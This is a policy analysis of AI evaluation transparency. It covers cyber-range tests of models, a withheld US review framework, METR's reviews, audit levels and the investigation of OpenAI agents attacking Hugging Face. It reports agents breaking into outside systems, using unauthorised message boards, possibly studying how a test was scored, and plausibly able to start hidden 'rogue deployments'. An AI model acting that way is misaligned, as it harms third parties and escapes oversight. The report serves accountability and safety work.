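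Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes a network with three separate sections, for corporate systems, management and research. Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no network password. Its task was to obtain the scrambled form of the password for the research section's main administrator account, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. It received no other guidance.

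| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

From these figures, a reader can calculate with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in all twelve attempts, has a success rate of at least 78% on this network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, though the article also gives the median. A typical run took almost three times as long and cost over three times as much, which is still very cheap for an attack on a well-defended network.

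But the 78% applies only to this network. Running a model twelve times on one network measures how consistently it performs there. To estimate how many other networks it could break into, the institute would need to test it on many different ones, each of which might take months to build.

The published conditions also let readers judge how far the result might mislead them.

| Condition of the test | Effect on the result |
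|---|---|
| The model's cyber safeguards were off | Success was easier than with the public version |
| Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack | Success was easier |
| One of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons | Success was probably easier |
| The software lacked repairs issued since September 2026 | Success was probably easier |
| A set-up error gave the models extra access at the start | Success was easier |
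| The model had no internet access and no human help | Success was harder |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Could go either way |

The most important error was a misconfigured router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. The test therefore shows what the models can do once an attacker is inside the network, but not that they could have got in. The institute plans to test the two starting points, inside and outside the network, separately in the next version. Readers know about the error because the institute disclosed it, even though it weakens the institute's most striking published result.

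An outsider also can't check everything. Repeating the test would take both the simulated network and a version of the model without its usual safeguards. OpenAI gives its more permissive version only to approved security specialists, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute reports that the models did original security research, forming hypotheses and building their own tools, and that it hadn't seen this in its earlier simulated networks. An expert would need detailed records of the runs to confirm how original the work was. But complete records could also teach an attacker how to break into hardened networks, so they are an information hazard and a good candidate for tiered access.

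The institute also could not quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier tests. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier test on a small, weakly defended network. The two results make it clear that models have improved quickly, but nobody can calculate a rate from them. The institute has not yet run other developers' models on Zero Energy, so the test does not show whether OpenAI is ahead.

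The public can make only limited use of the institute's findings because the institute published them after customers had access to the model. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, OpenAI released the model with tighter safeguards on about 17 November, and the institute's public report came two weeks later. OpenAI had disclosed its own "Critical" rating for the model at release, and the institute's results supported that rating.

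The institute has also been open about its own failures. Its *Incident Report* of August 2026 disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test. The institute published this account and a technical report a week after discovering the problem. Under California law, a developer might not have had to report such an incident; if it had, it would have had 15 days to send the state a confidential report.

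### The unpublished American framework

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine some models for up to 30 days before release. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but didn't publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

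On 7 August Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme. It made the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to government records unless one of nine exemptions applies. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates the government's cybersecurity policy, along with the White House science office and the commerce and treasury departments. It also asked the court for a preliminary injunction.

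In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the organisation argues for disclosure on the grounds that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release their products and which customers get access to them, without any law passed by Congress. The organisation thinks frontier models should face rigorous government tests. But it says the administration has punished and rewarded companies for political reasons before, so nobody should have to take its fairness on trust. The complaint calls the scheme a "secret de facto regulatory regime", which Law360 quotes in *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

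After the lawsuit was filed, the government had handed over 132 pages by mid-September. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who received them from Protect Democracy, wrote that the framework had been only "very partly" revealed (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report with the court that narrowed the request to four categories: the text of the framework, the terms on which companies take part in a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the "trusted partners" who may use a model before its release, and records of the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse.

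The government answered the narrower request on 30 October. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter and the accompanying index, both of which Protect Democracy posted online. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported that the government had refused despite the September agreement.

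| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects information that the government has properly classified for national security. Exemption 3 covers records that another law keeps secret, here a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information, and Exemption 5 protects certain internal advice, including communications with the president and with government lawyers. No entry in the index is described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

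The index shows that officials were approving early users by 25 June, more than a month before they finished the framework, and were still doing so in mid-September. The scheme was therefore affecting who could use new models, and when, before its rules were finished.

### Could the government publish its criteria?

The government's strongest case is for withholding the names of the trusted partners, which account for about three-quarters of the withheld pages. According to the letter, officials took the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national-security purposes. Companies might stop sharing such lists if their rivals could read them. Foreign spies could also use a list of the organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model to work out where they might steal or misuse it. But the government could publish the number of partners it had approved,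 and their industries, without naming them.

There is also a reasonable argument for keeping the tests secret, because developers could train their models on published questions. A foreign government that knew the thresholds would learn which abilities worry American officials most, and perhaps which attacks they don't expect to stop. According to the letter, disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security".

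This argument is weaker for the framework itself, because the companies with most to gain from gaming the rules have already reviewed a draft. The claim that the framework is classified also seems to conflict with the August report that it was not. Both may be true, since officials can classify a document after someone requests it if they follow a stricter procedure, but a judge may want to know what changed. Exemption 5 may also not protect a finished policy. In 2013 a federal judge ordered the government to release an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had distributed it widely and were using it as policy. That ruling would not help Protect Democracy if the court accepts that the framework is properly classified, and courts usually defer to the executive on that question.

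The law also requires the government to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the secret parts. The office claims that none of the 60 pages contains such a part. A seven-page policy would normally include details of who runs the review, how long it lasts, which kinds of risk it covers and what happens if a model does badly. The office could disclose all of this without revealing a test question or a numerical threshold.

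Other public bodies already publish criteria without publishing test content. The 2026 policy on dangerous pathogens lists the seven outcomes that can bring research under its funding ban, without explaining how to achieve them. Aviation regulators publish their one-in-a-billion target but let manufacturers keep their designs secret. OpenAI publishes the capabilities that make a model count as "Critical" for cybersecurity. The UK institute went further and described the layout and defences of its test network, including the protection it had switched off.

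The comparison with the UK institute is limited because the institute doesn't decide whether a company may release a model. It therefore has no release criteria to reveal, and developers have less reason to train models to fit its tests. Still, a body that affects who may use a product has a stronger duty to explain its rules than one that only publishes findings.

American agencies have shown that they can publish useful guidance on AI testing. In October 2026 the federal cybersecurity agency and the National Security Agency led the release of voluntary advice that recommends independent testing and covers how to prevent AI models from escaping their test environments. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the government's most detailed guidance on the subject. Developers and outsiders can compare a company's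 test environment with that advice. They can't make a similar comparison with the framework for reviewing models, and a small developer hoping to release a powerful model can't find out in advance what the government will expect of it.

Secrecy also makes it hard for officials to defend themselves. If the government approves one company's model in a week and keeps a rival's for a month, the reason could be a difference in risk or a political grudge. If the government published its criteria and briefly explained each decision, the company that waited longer could at least argue that its model met the same standard. The government could begin by publishing how many models it has examined, how long each review took and how often it asked a company to delay a release or limit access. None of these figures would reveal the content of a test.

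## Outside reviewers inside AI companies

AI companies already show a few outside reviewers evidence that they keep from the public. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has done much of this reviewing. Its staff publish their conclusions but promise to protect the company's secrets. Readers can't check the hidden evidence, so they have to judge the conclusions partly by what the reviewers saw, who chose the questions, who paid and who controlled the text.

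### Reviews, assessments and audits

In a review, the developer argues in writing that its model is safe enough, and an outsider looks for weaknesses in the argument. In an independent assessment, the outsider gathers the evidence and writes the argument. In a formal audit, the outsider checks the company's claims and practices against a standard and states how much confidence the checks justify.

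In October 2025, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions, which it calls sabotage risk. METR read the unredacted report, sent Anthropic written questions and interviewed employees. METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's stated reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. The questions also helped Anthropic notice a misunderstanding among its staff about whether its training methods might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. But METR had to assume that many of the answers were honest, and it acknowledged that its methods would not stop a developer determined to game the review.

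Five months later METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but said several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence a reviewer reporting before a release wouldn't have.

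METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers also saw extensive internal data. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

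The second review also shows what access can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the public and private versions of Anthropic's report said about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The public version said the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, but only someone who had read the private version could tell how close that estimate was to two.

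### What a formal audit would add

A review that finds no problems may have been thorough or cursory. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* so that readers can tell which. They stress that their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Usual length | Access | What it would probably miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of the model with safeguards on and off, and some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
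| 2. Moderate | Months | Samples of training and test records, safety documents, and staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | All models, and any system or decision the auditor wants to examine | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records as well | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

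An auditor at the lowest level might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second level, the auditor might also repeat the company's own tests and confirm that the company followed its release procedure. Audits at both levels can find mistakes but are unlikely to detect fraud. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought that no audit had gone beyond the first level. They wanted the leading developers to reach the second soon, and thought the third and fourth might become feasible in 2027 if companies and governments invested quickly.

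The levels would make it harder for a company to advertise a brief inspection as a thorough one. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models. They therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw it when those conditions change. Such a rule would have helped the Boeing 737 MAX's regulators, who were relying on an old description of its software.

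They also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A separate body would accredit auditors and could withdraw accreditation, much as an American board oversees the accountants who audit listed companies. Several contributors to the proposal work for METR and other organisations that might carry out these audits, so they have a stake in the idea but also know the practical obstacles well.

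### METR's Frontier Risk Report

An outsider who assesses several companies at once can ask each of them the same questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a first attempt, covering the dangers of AI agents that companies use internally. METR proceeded in this order:

1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also supplied confidential information about how they used and monitored AI.
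2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its confidential information METR could publish. Until it had approved something, it could leave the exercise without the public learning that it had taken part.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. The draft was for notice, not for approval, though METR made small changes in response to comments.
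5. In May 2026 METR published the report, with a statement about redactions at the top.

METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents did not have the means to make such a deployment very hard to detect and shut down. The companies had no right to block these conclusions, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval. The report also covered models before their release, a stage the public can rarely read about.

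The redaction statement lets an outsider publish honestly about secret evidence. METR told readers that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had removed information important to the conclusions. But METR decided what counted as important, and it acknowledged that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text.

A more serious weakness is that companies can leave silently. Suppose six companies join such an exercise, two receive alarming private reports, and both leave. The public report would cover only the four without alarming findings, and readers would not know about the other two. METR could prevent this by announcing the participants at the start. Fewer companies might then join, which is a reasonable excuse for withholding the names in a pilot, but a poor one in an exercise that METR wants to repeat regularly.

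METR wrote that it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. It contested relatively few redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. One reader replied beneath the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

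Leaving out claims that can't be defended is ordinary caution. The lack of comparisons is a bigger loss, because legislators and customers would want to know whether one company's monitoring was much worse than the others'. METR had seen enough to form a view on this, and probably nobody else outside the companies had.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents when hundreds of them attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without naming OpenAI. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the break-in the next day and told the public on 21 July.

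On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, did the work. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), sets out the terms. The investigators took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, what reasons they gave and whether they hid their actions. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned repairs.

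The visit was planned for two days. In their first draft, the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days on site in all. The number of transcripts they could read rose from about 285 to about 1,300. To test whether the collection was complete, they chose 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because of this check, they did not have to rely on OpenAI's word that its main records were complete.

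The investigators could not read everything, because many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise the transcripts. Copies of the same model had made up about 5% of the attackers. The investigators found that it made mistakes and often accepted the attacking agents' point of view uncritically, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. A competitor's model might have been more independent, but using one could have meant sending OpenAI's secrets to a rival.

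OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details of how the main model was trained and used. It commented on tone and emphasis, and the investigators made some changes in response. The investigators say in their redaction statement that, apart from removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

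Even on these terms, the investigation corrected many reports of the incident, which had described the agents as trying to steal the answers to a test. The investigators found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. The investigators had not seen it before publication and could not vouch for it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report covers the events before and after the attack but leaves out the instructions OpenAI gave the agents.

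### The defence and the critics

The investigators accept that they made compromises. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and they write that this affected how they drafted and edited the report and handled redactions. They stand by their conclusions. They add that OpenAI answered their questions, let them speak to nine of its researchers in some depth and gave them more data on request. They think the investigation sets an excellent precedent.

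Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, published a letter on the incident (Casar 2026), in which he had asked OpenAI on 10 August to release the logs to the public. OpenAI replied on 31 August by pointing to material that was already public, including the METR report. Casar (2026) answered, "Providing hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release." A week later, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused the investigators any information. Blumenthal (2026) also cited researchers who had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's.

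The most persuasive criticism is of the investigation's scope. OpenAI has said that its agents were using unauthorised message boards during training as early as May, and that they continued to compromise the company's systems after 13 July. The agreed scope excluded both, so the investigators could not say whether the July attack was exceptional or part of a pattern. That question matters more for predicting the next incident than most of the seven they did answer.

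The outside reviewers also could not run the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented anyone from testing how the model would behave in slightly different circumstances. Accident investigators would have similar trouble if an airline sealed off the wreckage for safety reasons.

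Some critics went further and said that no other industry would call this investigation independent. That is too harsh on the findings, because the investigators chose their methods, tested the data and published many of their own doubts. But it describes the arrangement fairly, since OpenAI decided whether there would be an investigation.

### Comparison with an accident board

In July, before it began this investigation, METR described what a proper one would involve. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises METR's recommendations. The table compares them with the terms of the OpenAI investigation and the powers of the NTSB, the American air-accident investigator.

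| | METR's July proposal | The OpenAI investigation | The NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Companies, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work | OpenAI, by invitation | The board, under federal law |
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site | Usually 12 to 18 months |
| Scope | What the agents did and why training produced it | Seven questions about an 18-day period | The board decides |
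| Physical evidence or models | The ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model | The board can subpoena it |
| Records | Complete transcripts and searches of training data | About 1,300 transcripts and the main message board; causes in training out of scope | The board can subpoena them |
| Witnesses | Staff interviews | Nine researchers, who cooperated voluntarily | The board can compel testimony |
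| Funding | Not specified | No fee, about $400,000 in free computing | Public money |
| Control of the text | Not specified | OpenAI could redact non-public information | The board, which can publish trade secrets if safety requires it |
| Recommendations | A judgment on whether the company's repairs would work | Out of scope | The board makes them but cannot enforce them |

The NTSB depends on a manufacturer's engineers, much as OpenAI's outside reviewers relied on its staff. The main difference is that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary at every stage, whereas a court can punish a company that refuses an NTSB subpoena, and the manufacturer can't remove a finding from the final report.

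METR published the report of its voluntary investigation five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident. An air-crash inquiry often takes more than a year, and several generations of AI models may appear in that time. Under METR's proposal, investigators would first publish a narrow report on the basic facts and then carry out a longer investigation of the causes, which could provide both speed and depth. In the OpenAI case, nobody has the power to require the longer investigation.

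### Demands for a public investigation

Proposals for compulsory powers began before METR had finished. On 23 July, Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) described a bipartisan bill from six members of the House of Representatives. It would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo security audits by independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department.

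A week later a group of AI policy and safety organisations asked the Trump administration to investigate with the help of independent auditors. According to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, they wanted to know how the breach happened and whether the existing safeguards and reporting arrangements were adequate. On 31 July a much wider coalition, including consumer, environmental and civil-rights groups, asked Congress to open its own inquiry. Its letter, Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), argues that voluntary commitments can't compel a company to take part or hold it to account when it fails. Representatives Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing in a request posted by the House Homeland Security Democrats.

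Publishing all the logs Casar requested could help other attackers, because they describe weaknesses in several companies' systems and contain credentials that the agents found. Vetted researchers could read them instead. Most of Casar's unanswered questions don't require the logs. He asked how often OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised access to the internet, whether anyone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, and whether OpenAI had informed any government agency. OpenAI could answer these with a number, a date or a yes or no. The answers might embarrass the company or help people who sue it, but they seem unlikely to help a hacker.

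*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, used the incident to argue for stronger duties to share information. They want a permanent solution, and in September Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported their call for a new federal agency to investigate such incidents. They compare it with the NTSB, which can also require companies to preserve evidence.

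Preserving evidence may matter even more for AI than for aviation, because a company can delete a model or overwrite its logs during normal operations, while wreckage stays where it fell until someone moves it. In the Hugging Face case, many of the transcripts already had small gaps, apparently in part because the agents' test environments had reset. An agency would need the power to order a company to keep the model, the logs and the relevant training data as soon as the company reported an incident.

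The agency would also have to choose its cases. METR's Frontier Risk Report listed 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions. If each needed as much computing as the Hugging Face investigation, the total would be about $18 million, excluding salaries. Most were much smaller, so the agency could keep a short record of each and investigate only the worst in depth. The agency should probably be separate from any office that tests models before release, because its investigators may have to ask why the government's own tests missed the problem. Congress separated the NTSB from the aviation regulator for the same reason.

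### What outside review costs

If an audit at the third level costs $5 million a year, five frontier developers would pay $25 million a year in total. Each audit would take 0.025% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, and 1% at a company with $500 million, the threshold in California's law. The 1% would be a burden but still affordable. Cost is therefore a weak reason to exempt the largest companies from audits, though a better reason to exempt small ones.

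The estimates may be too low for investigations of complicated incidents. The free computing in the Hugging Face case covered six days and was worth about as much as a whole audit at the lowest level. Automated analysis might become cheaper, but agents are also producing more records for investigators to read.

Qualified people may be scarcer than money. Between August and October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. Keeping a team of that size in each of five companies all year would take twelve or thirteen people for this subject alone. A government could afford to pay them, but it would have to compete with the companies under review to hire them.

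METR refuses payment from the companies it assesses, which removes an obvious conflict of interest. It still depends on them for access and free computing, so a company can punish an unwelcome report by not inviting METR back. Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to the usual arrangement of companies paying their own auditors, and their third level requires funding from another source. A levy on all large developers, with a public body choosing the reviewers, would solve the payment problem, but only a legal right of access would prevent companies from shutting out reviewers whose reports they dislike.

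### Trade secrets and redaction

Companies have a legitimate reason to worry about sharing secrets with outside reviewers. METR holds confidential material from several rival companies, which makes it an attractive target. In March 2026, someone stole one of its access keys and used about $600,000 worth of computing on public models over three weeks. In May, while attackers were searching METR's systems for weaknesses, a fault in its public website could have exposed a database of unpublished test data, including data from confidential models that should not have been stored there. An outside researcher reported the fault, and METR (2026) found no sign that the attackers had used it.

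METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public website from its internal systems. It protects the most sensitive information, such as companies' training methods and release dates, more strictly than ordinary test results. Reviewers can also work on the company's premises and take little information away, as they did at OpenAI. These measures reduce the risk of a leak, and companies already accept a similar risk when they open their records to financial auditors and possible buyers. The near misses are therefore a better reason to set security standards for reviewers than to refuse review.

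A company can also give outside reviewers access and then keep most of what they saw from the public. The terms of METR's recent work show how much these restrictions vary.

| Work | Evidence | Company's control of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and confidential information from four companies | Each could redact its own information, but none could block publication |
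| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Transcripts, messages and interviews | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report | Anthropic could redact anything or veto publication, but did neither |
| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |
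| Test of Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Use of the model and some internal information | Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text |

The edited summary of the Mythos 5.2 test appeared in Anthropic's system card, and METR (2026) republished it with a note explaining how the text came about. Without the note, readers might have mistaken the summary for METR's unedited opinion.

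The November assessment of Anthropic's research is the hardest case. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times that rate. METR said Anthropic had let it share its main conclusions about risk freely but had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The report included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential details that might speed up its competitors.

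That reason is partly about trade secrecy and partly about safety, since helping rivals move faster could leave everyone less time to prepare. It may be a good reason, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Another expert might reach a different conclusion from it. When a company redacts this much, at least one other body, such as a government AI institute, should read the full version and publish whether it agrees. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar at their third level, where an oversight body would receive the unredacted report and could inspect the audit itself.

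### Would tougher terms discourage companies?

The investigators at OpenAI worried that an unwelcome report would make companies less willing to invite outsiders. An invented example shows why they might have been right to be tactful. Suppose ten serious incidents happen, each with ten findings the public ought to know. Companies invite a tactful reviewer to investigate eight of them, and the public learns six findings from each, or 48 in all. They invite a blunt reviewer to investigate only four, and the public learns nine findings from each, or 36 in all. The public learns more from the tactful reviewer as long as companies decide whom to invite. If the law gave the blunt reviewer access to all ten incidents, the public would learn 90 findings.

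This makes METR's compromises easier to defend, but it also strengthens the case for compulsory access. Nobody knows the real numbers. A company might prefer a strict reviewer if customers and regulators learned to ignore lenient ones, but there are few signs of that so far.

Compulsory investigations could make companies less eager to find their own incidents. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a company with worse monitoring might never have found out. The law would therefore have to require companies to monitor their agents, keep the logs and report what they find. It could also protect an engineer who reports a fault early, as Danish law protects air traffic controllers, while still requiring the company to hand over its records.
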